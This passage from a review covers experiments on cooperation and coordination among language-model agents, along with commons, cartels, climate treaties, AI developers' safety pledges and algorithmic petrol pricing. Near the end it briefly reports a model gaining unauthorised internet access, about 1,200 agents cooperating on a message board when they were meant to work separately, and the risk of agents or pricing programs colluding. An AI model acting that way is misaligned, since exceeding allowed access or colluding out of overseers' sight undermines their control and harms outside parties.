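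A contract changes the payoffs by requiring payments between players. If all three agree that anyone who keeps their unit must pay 0.3 to each of the other two, keeping it still gains 0.5 but costs 0.6, so each player does better by contributing, no matter what the others do. If the contract takes effect only when all three accept it, a player who expects the others to accept should accept too, as with a treaty's minimum-participation clause.

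Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four methods can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. Repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough, and the proof for reputation assumes that players can also see the records of their partners' past partners. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every method, since players can ignore one another's records, refuse to delegate or reject the contract. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which equilibrium the agents reach.

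The agents had to design the mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed one, they all voted, and they played under the winning proposal. Six models played in every combination in four games, three of which had only two players. The scores below combine all four games. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Method | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
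|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners also shown | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Without any of the four methods, this switching removed the few agents that still cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it removed the agents that failed to use the opportunity to cooperate. GPT-4o, for instance, often declined to delegate even when that was the better choice.

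Reputation worked much less well than the theorem allows. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated less when they could see more of their partners' history, perhaps because some of the models handled long records poorly. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under reputation rose, even though players then had less to lose by defecting. The long-term calculation that the theory describes therefore does not fully explain the cooperation in these games.

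In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good for a player as keeping the unit, whatever the others did. Agents found it harder to design good mediators for this game than for the prisoner's dilemma. But these results provide little evidence about large groups. A mediator that requires everyone to delegate fails if one player refuses, and the risk of a refusal grows with the number of players. Cooperation in a repeated game also becomes harder to sustain when more players must trust one another. Groups in Willis and colleagues' simulation also played repeatedly, but they could have 64 anonymous members and knew which round was last.

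The experiment also provided trustworthy mediators and enforced every contract at no cost, but outside the laboratory someone has to provide the mediators and enforce the contracts. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same methods could help agents collude against people outside the agreement.

### Learning from others and voting on norms

Agents may also have to govern a resource without knowing how their actions affect their payoffs. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents decide how much effort to put into fishing without being told how effort determines the catch or how quickly the fish grow back. Each agent must consume a fixed amount every round or starve, and agents can pay to punish one another. A run ends when the fish run out, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

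Two features might help agents cooperate. They can see how well some of the others have done and learn from them, and they can propose norms in words and vote for one that the whole group will see. In tests with three models, Gupta and colleagues removed these features separately and together, and found the following average survival times.

| What agents could do | Rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16 |
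| Learn from others' results | 18 |
| Vote on a norm | 27 |

The published averages imply that groups with both voting and social learning lasted about 23 rounds, so adding social learning to voting seems to have done more harm than good. An agent that copies whoever has caught the most may be copying someone who is exhausting the lake. Voting helped most in groups whose agents started with selfish norms. These groups lasted 38 rounds on average when they could vote but not learn from others. Voting did not help every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds on average, compared with 32 for the other two models.

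In the main experiment, which included both features and seven models, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer than every other model when fish grew back quickly. It tried different levels of fishing and adjusted the group's norm, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 settled early on cautious norms and changed them little. DeepSeek-R1 had no clear advantage when fish grew back slowly. Survival is an imperfect measure of cooperation in this game because agents could also fail by taking too little. Some groups that started with altruistic norms caught so few fish that a member starved.

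## Language-model agents that must coordinate tacitly

Agents that can talk can vote on a norm, but agents from different developers may have no shared channel. They must then coordinate as Schelling's parachutists do, by each choosing the option that stands out. They can fail if different options stand out to them or if they expect different things of one another.

### Focal points for language models

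Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did the same three tasks (picking, guessing and coordinating), but their supposed partner was another language model. Aharon and colleagues multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 and full agreement on one of five options scores 5.

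| Players | Amsterdam, picking | Amsterdam, coordinating | Nottingham, picking | Nottingham, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

The models matched or beat people in almost every comparison, but they agreed nearly as often when they were just picking an option without trying to coordinate. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by at most 0.29. Much of the models' agreement therefore comes from tending to make the same choices by default.

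One of those habits is choosing the first option in the list. Each question appeared in only three random orders, with 30 runs of each, so a model that always chose the first option would give the same answer in any two runs that shared an order. If the index pools all 90 runs, this rule would score about 2.3 on average with five options, which is more than people scored in either city. The same rule would score 1 if each agent saw the list in a separate random order. The comparison may therefore overstate how well the models coordinate relative to people.

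When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, the models coordinated about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The answers to some of the Nottingham questions suggest why. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night from five times of the week, while the models split between two answers. From a list of prizes, people chose money and the models most often chose chocolate. Many models chose 1979 from the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 because it is the only prime number, which few people would notice.

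When a prompt placed the model and its partner in Nottingham and asked it to choose as a person from there would, the models chose Saturday night almost every time. Similar prompts raised the Llama models' average coordination scores to 2.59 in Amsterdam and 2.66 in Nottingham, and the Qwen models' to 2.80 and 2.31. The prompt did not help when the models had to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, where people favoured Florida. A different prompt, which recommended the option least like the others, led the models to choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. They then agreed with one another about as often as people did, but on a different answer.

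More reasoning did not improve coordination. Aharon and colleagues could set the reasoning effort of two models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, and higher settings sometimes made the results worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then chose the first option anyway. When given the prompt about Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league. More thought can uncover more reasons for an option to stand out, but this helps only if the partner finds the same reason and gives it the same priority.

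### Copies, other models and people

Identical programs make the same choices, but copies of a language model don't always do so, because they may sample their answers at random or see the options in different orders. They do share the training that shaped their habits, and Aharon and colleagues report that models from one family coordinated better than models from several. They also write that people coordinated better than models from a single family in Nottingham, although the paper's figures put the Llama models ahead. An agent that does well with copies of itself may therefore do worse with another developer's agent, much as the Hanabi programs failed with partners from separate training runs.

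Coordination with people was worse still. When Aharon and colleagues combined people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, under the ordinary instructions to coordinate, the index fell by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, to about 1.3 in both. This figure averages pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. If half the answers came from the model and those answers were completely scattered, mixed pairs in Nottingham matched hardly more often than chance. If the model agreed with itself more than that, they did worse than chance.

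This test is harsh because the model was trying to match another model, while the people were trying to match each other. The losses shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham with the prompt about culture, which named a human partner. Knowing who the partner is can therefore matter as much as knowing what stands out, though the prompt changed both at once.

People and models coordinated well when the game offered a cue that both recognised. In the Bargaining Table, two players silently assign each disc on a board to one of themselves. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. As in the human experiments with discs, players could use position to judge who should have each one. When a GPT-oss model played against the recorded choices of students, the pair earned 60.8 points in total, compared with 51.5 for two people.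 Giving each disc to the nearer player, a rule that requires no language or culture, earned 65.6.

### Conventions and collective bias

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a convention even if no option stands out at first. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a version of the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). In each encounter, two random members of a population of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters but did not mention a population or offer a reward for wider agreement.

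Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter, as did larger populations of up to 200 agents. But they settled on some letters far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. A population could also favour one letter even when its members had no initial preference.

Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M developed a bias towards M as they interacted. In their first encounter, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split, so testing the model with an empty memory would not have revealed the bias. After a first match they nearly always repeated their letter, and after a first mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row, when agents that had played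 M and then Q returned to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore became more common by the third encounter, and agents that met it more often had more reason to use it.

Agents can agree quickly because they already share a rule, without developing a convention through their encounters. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), five models matched in all of their first twenty encounters by choosing the first name on the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues had ruled out this explanation by shuffling the letters for each agent at every encounter.

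Critics raised another possibility, that the models had read about naming games in training and were repeating the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the aim was to study how models behave in an established experiment, not to show that conventions arise under any conditions. Training data could more easily explain why populations agree than why they show a collective bias. Accounts of the naming game give a model no reason to prefer M to Q after the same sequence of failures, and different models favoured different letters.

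Flint Ashery and colleagues also introduced committed agents that always used the rival letter. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent. This share depended on the model and on whether the established letter was the one its populations favoured. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. In the later benchmark, two models tipped at 20 per cent, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two never tipped. The threshold of about a quarter found in experiments with people is therefore a poor guide to how many committed agents it takes to change a convention among language models.

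### Group size and predictability

Running thousands of language-model agents through repeated encounters would be slow and expensive, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) simulated them in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They limited the choice to two words and each agent's memory to the words it and its partners chose in its last five encounters, which left only 1,365 possible memory states. For each state, they extracted the probabilities that a model assigned to the two words, and simulated agents chose their words using those probabilities. In tests, these simulations closely matched populations that queried the models directly.

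The researchers built such tables for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. They used eleven pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman". In populations of 24, interaction changed the models' initial preferences in three ways:

- Amplification: populations chose the word that individuals already preferred more often than individuals did. This happened with "American" and "Mexican", where the favoured word was "Mexican".
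- Induction: neutral individuals formed populations with a clear preference, such as for "African" over "White".
- Reversal: populations settled on the word that individuals had initially disfavoured. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but their populations usually settled on "gay".

The standard naming game predicts only that populations will amplify their agents' individual biases, because an agent's bias in that game does not depend on its memory. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents from all four language models had nearly the same tendencies, but populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

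Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning a divergence between what individual agents prefer and what the population settles on. They distinguish this from misalignment with human values and make no claim about which word a population should choose. People could prefer the outcome of a population that is misaligned in this sense, or object to an outcome that matches its agents' preferences.

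As populations grew, their choice became more predictable. GPT-4o agents, for instance, had no initial preference between "White" and "African".

| Agents | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above some size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was 2 agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Size could also reverse the bias. Llama's bias switched from "straight" to "gay" only in populations of six or more, so a test with two agents would have missed it.

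This is partly because luck averages out in large groups. Suppose that after a few encounters each agent independently uses the favoured word 55 per cent of the time. The probability that more than half the agents use it is then 57 per cent in a group of 3, 84 per cent in a group of 101, and over 99.9 per cent in a group of 1,001. In a small population, a few early matches on the other word can cause it to spread to everyone before this advantage takes effect.

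To describe very large populations, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field theory, which ignores random fluctuations and follows only the share of agents in each memory state. If x_k is the share in state k, it changes at the rate

−x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents leaving the state and the sum counts those arriving.

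When all agents use the same word, the population is at a fixed point, where the shares of the two words stop changing. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, agreement on the favoured word is stable, and sometimes agreement on the other word is too. When both are stable, the starting shares determine which word the population settles on, and a large population that starts with empty memories always moves towards the favoured word. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither agreement is stable, and large populations kept using both words.

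The thresholds depend on simulation details such as how much the agents remember. In a richer version, where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, populations still developed biases that grew with population size, but Flint and colleagues did not establish whether reversals occur there too. Every population consisted of copies of one model, and any two agents could meet. A small shared tendency can accumulate most easily under these conditions.

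### When populations mix models

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed one population from eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model in the same family. Every agent had a memory of 20 labels. At the start, the researchers filled it with copies of a meaningless string assigned to that agent's model. In each encounter, one agent said a label and another added it to its memory.

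In all seven families tested, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When the population had equal numbers of two models, the stronger one's label won 67 per cent of the time for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81 per cent for Claude 5 and 83 per cent for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of the time, too close to a third each to identify a leader.

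Minegishi and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each model follows the majority in its own memory. If 12 of an agent's 20 remembered labels are the same, picking one at random would produce that label 60 per cent of the time. Language models produce it more often, and larger models favour the majority label most strongly. Agents that run on larger models therefore keep repeating their original label after those that run on smaller models have begun to switch.

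The prompt offered no reward for matching, so the experiment measures influence more than deliberate coordination. It still complicates the single-model results, because testing each model in a population of copies would not reveal which one will lead a mixed group.

### Bargaining among three agents

When agents prefer different agreements, each needs to anticipate what the others will accept. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested this with three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. After discussion, one representative made a single final offer and all three voted on it.

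GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which three groups had conflicting interests and exactly one of eight plans was a compromise that benefited all three. It played each game with two forms of discussion, which gave 24 final offers under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 offers passed, and each left one group worse off. This broadly fits Baron and Ferejohn's prediction that a proposer will benefit only the groups whose votes it needs. Under unanimity, two offers passed. In theory, all 24 should have passed, because a proposer who expects voters to reject any plan that leaves them worse off should offer the compromise rather than end with no agreement.

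Ali then studied the failures under unanimity with a simpler game and another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. These were the payoffs in one case.

| Plan | Proposer | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second party's request | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second party voted against the offer, so everyone got the no-agreement payoffs. The proposer could have had 57 from a plan that the others had reason to accept. In all 60 games of the main experiment, the party that stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan asked for one that would benefit everybody. Even with that request and a reminder that all three votes were necessary, the proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games. When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, the proposer offered one in 31 games.

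Proposers still fell short of what theory predicts. If voters accept any gain, a self-interested proposer should choose the compromise that gives it the highest payoff. Qwen did this in 2 games without the counts and 14 with them. Random choice among the four plans would have produced a mutually beneficial offer half the time, so the counts only raised Qwen's rate of such offers to chance.

The voters caused none of these failures. They approved all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the party facing a loss rejected each of the other 83. In human experiments, many proposals failed because people refused gains they considered too small. A group of language-model agents can therefore miss agreements even when its members accept any gain, because the proposer does not base its offer on how they will vote. Ali tested the counts on only one model and only under unanimity, so other models may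 not need them.

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which three players traded coloured chips. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, but each player had their own private values for the other colours. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in all, which the other two could accept or refuse. The study had 216 people play 144 games in groups of three. Language models and a purpose-built statistical program then played from the same starting positions, each in groups of its own kind.

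With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the possible gains from trade and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, at 42 to 45 per cent across the versions of the game. The statistical program did best, at 74 to 80 per cent. Players can fall short without making a mistake, since theory shows that no bargaining procedure can guarantee all the gains when players have private values and act in their own interest.

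People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested. GPT-4o often offered more, sometimes at a loss to itself, and other GPT-4o agents readily accepted. The group's total hides these losses because whatever one copy concedes, another gains. A partner that demanded more could exploit GPT-4o's tendency to concede. The statistical program benefited from playing with its own copies, because it assumed that others would accept any profitable trade, which was true of its copies but not always of people. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their results do not show how any of these players would do against the others.

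### Stakes and right answers

The language-model agents in these experiments played only for points or assigned payoffs, whereas the people in Qian and colleagues' study kept their gains as cash. An agent that spends a company's money has instructions, limits and perhaps a supervisor, any of which could change how much it concedes. Its partner may also have an incentive to learn how it makes decisions and take advantage of that.

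In the naming games, no word was better than another, so any agreement counted as success. Many tasks that people give to groups of agents, such as finding the fault in a program, have a right answer, and agreement helps only if the group settles on that answer. A strong model's influence would be useful if that model were right more often than the others, but it would also spread the model's mistakes. Larger populations in Flint and colleagues' simulations became more predictable, but they could not become more accurate because there was no correct word to find.

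## Observation outside the laboratory: commons, cartels, treaties and deployed software

Farmers who share a canal, firms that fix prices and states that sign treaties have far more at stake than participants in an experiment, and some have dealt with one another for generations. They also choose their own members and rules, so it is hard to tell whether a group's size and rules led its members to cooperate, or whether members who were already willing to cooperate chose that size and those rules.

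### Communities that share a resource

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examines communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water. Several of these resources had lasted for centuries under rules the users made themselves, although many economists expected users to ruin such resources unless a government took control or divided them into private property. In Törbel, a Swiss village, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter.

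Her account of three Japanese villages, which draws on research by Margaret McKean, describes detailed rules for monitoring and punishment. The villages set dates for cutting grass and wood on common land and limited what each household could take. Guards known as detectives patrolled on horseback and could demand cash and sake for themselves from anyone they caught breaking the rules. The village confiscated the harvest, and the offender had to pay to get their tools and horse back. Penalties rose with the seriousness of the offence, up to ostracism and finally banishment. A detective once found about thirty people, including some leading villagers, cutting poles before the opening date because their vegetables needed support. They donated to the village school instead of giving the usual sake.

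The trigger strategy would have ended the village's cooperation because of those poles. A small fine keeps the offender in the group. It also reassures everyone else that the guards are watching, which matters to people who obey the rules only as long as others do.

Guarding, like punishing, is a public good. Many of the communities that lasted made guarding easy or gave the guards something in return, such as the detectives' sake. Where irrigators take turns at a canal, the farmer who is next watches the one who is finishing, simply to avoid losing water.

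Ostrom described the lasting communities with eight general principles, after finding no specific rules that all of them shared. The community has clear boundaries, its rules suit local conditions, and most users can take part in changing them. Monitors answer to the users, penalties are graduated, and members have a cheap way to settle disputes. The government lets the users organise, and large systems consist of nested units. None of the clear failures she examined had more than three of these features.

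However, she chose her main cases because they had survived. If many vanished communities also had guards and graduated fines, finding these among the survivors would be weak evidence that they help. Her failed cases provide a comparison, but they are few, and most are modern fisheries or irrigation schemes that differ from an old mountain village in many other ways.

In "Group Size and Collective Action" (2001), Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal compared 28 forest councils in the Indian Himalayas and found that medium-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to pay for guards. A guard costs about the same whatever the size of the group, so each household pays less in a larger one. If the wage is 1,200 rupees, each household pays 60 rupees in a group of 20 households, but only 20 rupees in a group of 60. But collecting the money and keeping out those who haven't paid becomes harder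 as the group grows.

Wu Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in "Nonlinear Effects of Group Size on Collective Action and Resource Outcomes" (2013). In China's Wolong Nature Reserve, households monitored parcels of forest alone or in groups of up to 16. Medium-sized groups put in the most effort, and their forests grew back the most. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of group size. Larger groups gave members more chance to free ride but also enforced their own rules more strongly.

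Nobody assigned these group sizes at random, so a larger village may also have a bigger forest or more contact with officials, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure. The best size also depends on the task, so neither study supports a single ideal size.

### Price-fixing firms

Because price-fixing agreements are usually illegal, cartel members cannot take a cheat to court and must enforce the agreement themselves. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of many cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. The biggest difficulties were new competitors and adjusting the agreement when market conditions changed. Price wars often began as bargaining disputes.

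The five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, had such a dispute in 1993. Archer Daniels Midland, an American newcomer, wanted a larger share, and prices fell until the five agreed on a sales quota for each firm. They then reported their sales every month, and a firm that sold too much had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. This penalized the firm that exceeded its quota without a price war that would have hurt all five, much like the individual penalties in Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory. The cartel ended in 1995, after an Archer Daniels Midland executive had secretly recorded its meetings for the FBI.

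Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels with compensation schemes were less likely to break up of their own accord, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. This does not prove that retaliation destroys cartels, because a cartel that keeps punishing has probably already failed to deter cheating with threats. When a threat works, members seldom have to carry it out, as in the long laboratory games with punishment.

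The folk theorem implies that cartels are less stable when their members are impatient. Levenstein and Suslow found that market interest rates had little effect on whether international cartels broke up, but that breakups were more likely when members were financially weak and might need money quickly. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, however, they analysed more than 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice had prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found more breakups when real interest rates were high. Both results fit the theory, but they differ on which measure of impatience predicts breakups.

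Cartels are often larger than the groups that manage to cooperate in laboratory markets, where most players, unlike cartel members, cannot talk. In "Market Structure and Price Collusion" (1977), Arthur Fraas and Douglas Greer found a median of eight firms across about 600 American price-fixing cases. Larger cartels often relied on a trade association. The median is a poor guide to which group size makes collusion easiest, because two or three firms may keep prices high without ever meeting. Prosecutors then have no agreement to uncover, so the most successful small groups may be missing from the records.

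Court records also over-represent long-lived cartels. In "Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught" (1991), Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard estimated that American cartels faced at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of detection per year. At 15 per cent, the authorities would catch 15 per cent of the cartels that would otherwise collapse after one year, but 73 per cent of those that would otherwise last eight. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives eight years as the average life of the 1990s cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample. The average for all cartels could be much lower, or higher if the best-hidden ones last longest. The average also depends on the law. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* reports that the risk of breakup from any cause rose after 1995, when competition authorities pursued international cartels more actively.

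### Treaties on ozone and climate

States can make agreements openly, but Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties predicts that treaties will attract few members when cooperation is most valuable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, appears to contradict this prediction, since every member of the United Nations belongs to it. Climate agreements have had more trouble.

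| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Every UN member | Binding targets for developed countries only; the United States never ratified it and Canada left | Nearly every state, but the United States has left twice |
| Obligation | Phase out listed chemicals | Meet a negotiated emissions target | Choose and report a national target |
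| Penalty for failure | Warnings, then possible loss of treaty rights, including trade | 1.3 tonnes off the next allowance for each excess tonne | None |
| Trade with outsiders | Bans on listed chemicals and some products | No restrictions | No restrictions |

The Montreal Protocol included several of the remedies that bargaining theorists suggest. It took effect only once at least 11 states with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. Its trade bans made staying outside more costly as more countries joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Under Kyoto, by contrast, a country could escape the penalty for missing its target by leaving, and Canada, which was far from meeting its own, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

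But the two problems also had very different payoffs. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett cites a US government estimate that phasing out the chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country acted. The largest player's marginal return was therefore far above 1, so it had no reason to free ride. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, whereas cutting carbon emissions affects almost every part of an economy.

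The comparison therefore cannot establish how much the trade measures achieved. They probably helped bring in countries with less to gain, but nobody can observe the same treaty without them. The European Union began charging for the carbon content of some imports in 2026, and this policy may provide better evidence of whether trade measures can encourage climate policies elsewhere.

### Conditional pledges by AI developers

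AI developers, a smaller group, have been trying to reach an understanding without a treaty. A developer that slows down to work on safety loses time and perhaps customers, while everyone benefits from any reduction in the risk of a catastrophe. The developers are in an N-player dilemma only if each would prefer a general slowdown to a general race, and it is not clear that they all would.

In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revised its safety policy. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* describes two columns, one for what the company refuses to do regardless of its competitors, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but will not rule out alone. Anthropic had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid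 slowing development" (2026) that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic explained the reasoning in "When AI builds itself" (2026), arguing that a slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

Such a condition protects a company from exploitation, but if every developer waits for assurance about the others, they can all continue without breaking a promise. A minimum-participation clause would avoid this, but a condition that one company sets for itself doesn't bind anyone else.

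In September, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who would check whether it followed its own safety commitments. Anthropic could do this alone, but he left limits on the pace of development to agreements among companies, with government support, and among states. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk of xAI agreed but made no specific commitment. Starting with evaluators makes sense in theory, because a company can make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint only if it can observe theirs. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a voluntary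 pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Carrying out the promise has been harder. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic denied that this was true of all its discussions. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work and already had a business partnership with Accenture.

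OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not fulfill Altman's promise, because the projects were short, access was limited and none would check whether OpenAI kept its safety commitments. He criticizes both companies similarly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A vague phrase such as "employee-like access" lets each company claim to have matched the other while offering something different.

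On 30 November Anthropic went further without waiting for its rivals. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to improve its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and made up for part of the delay. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. In September OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of most of its strongest models after one gained unauthorised internet access, and it said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

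These delays count against the simplest prediction, that no developer will slow down first. But they were short, and developers may gain something from showing restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that competitors took more interest in those practices when they heard this from candidates. This is the kind of separate incentive that Olson thought large groups needed. Critics such as Gary Marcus already suspected in June that both companies' talk of a slowdown was marketing ahead of their share sales. Neither company has yet held back for long while a rival moved ahead, and Amodei now argues that only legislation can secure wide compliance.

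### Pricing software at petrol stations

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately cooperated on a shared message board. So developers cannot assume that programs will cooperate only when asked to. Competition authorities likewise worry that sellers' pricing programs will learn to keep prices high, as they did in simulations.

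Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect at German petrol stations, where advanced pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations must report every price change to a public database, but not what software they use, so the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, how strongly it responded to oil prices, and how strongly it responded to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

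Stations that buy such software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, assuming that headquarters often help pay for it. They then estimated how adoption affected the station's margin, the difference between its selling price and its costs.

| Local market | Effect on margins |
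|---|---|
| Average across all adopters | Up about 15% |
| One station, with no local competitor | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some of which adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all of which adopt | Up almost 40% |

The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because stations without competitors should also have gained if it had only helped stations predict demand. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues had estimated increases of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent in two-station markets where both adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the exact figures. The results also depend on the assumption that brands made no other changes at the same time that raised margins.

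The cause is less certain. Assad and colleagues could not force a station to cut its price and watch for retaliation, as Calvano and colleagues did with their simulated sellers. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The matching could be punishment that sustains collusion. But *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that fast, automatic responses can raise prices without any collusive strategy, because a station gains few customers by cutting its price if its competitor's software matches the cut within minutes. Assad and colleagues also could not tell from their data whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which could have coordinated their prices directly, or different programs that had each learned to avoid a price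 war.
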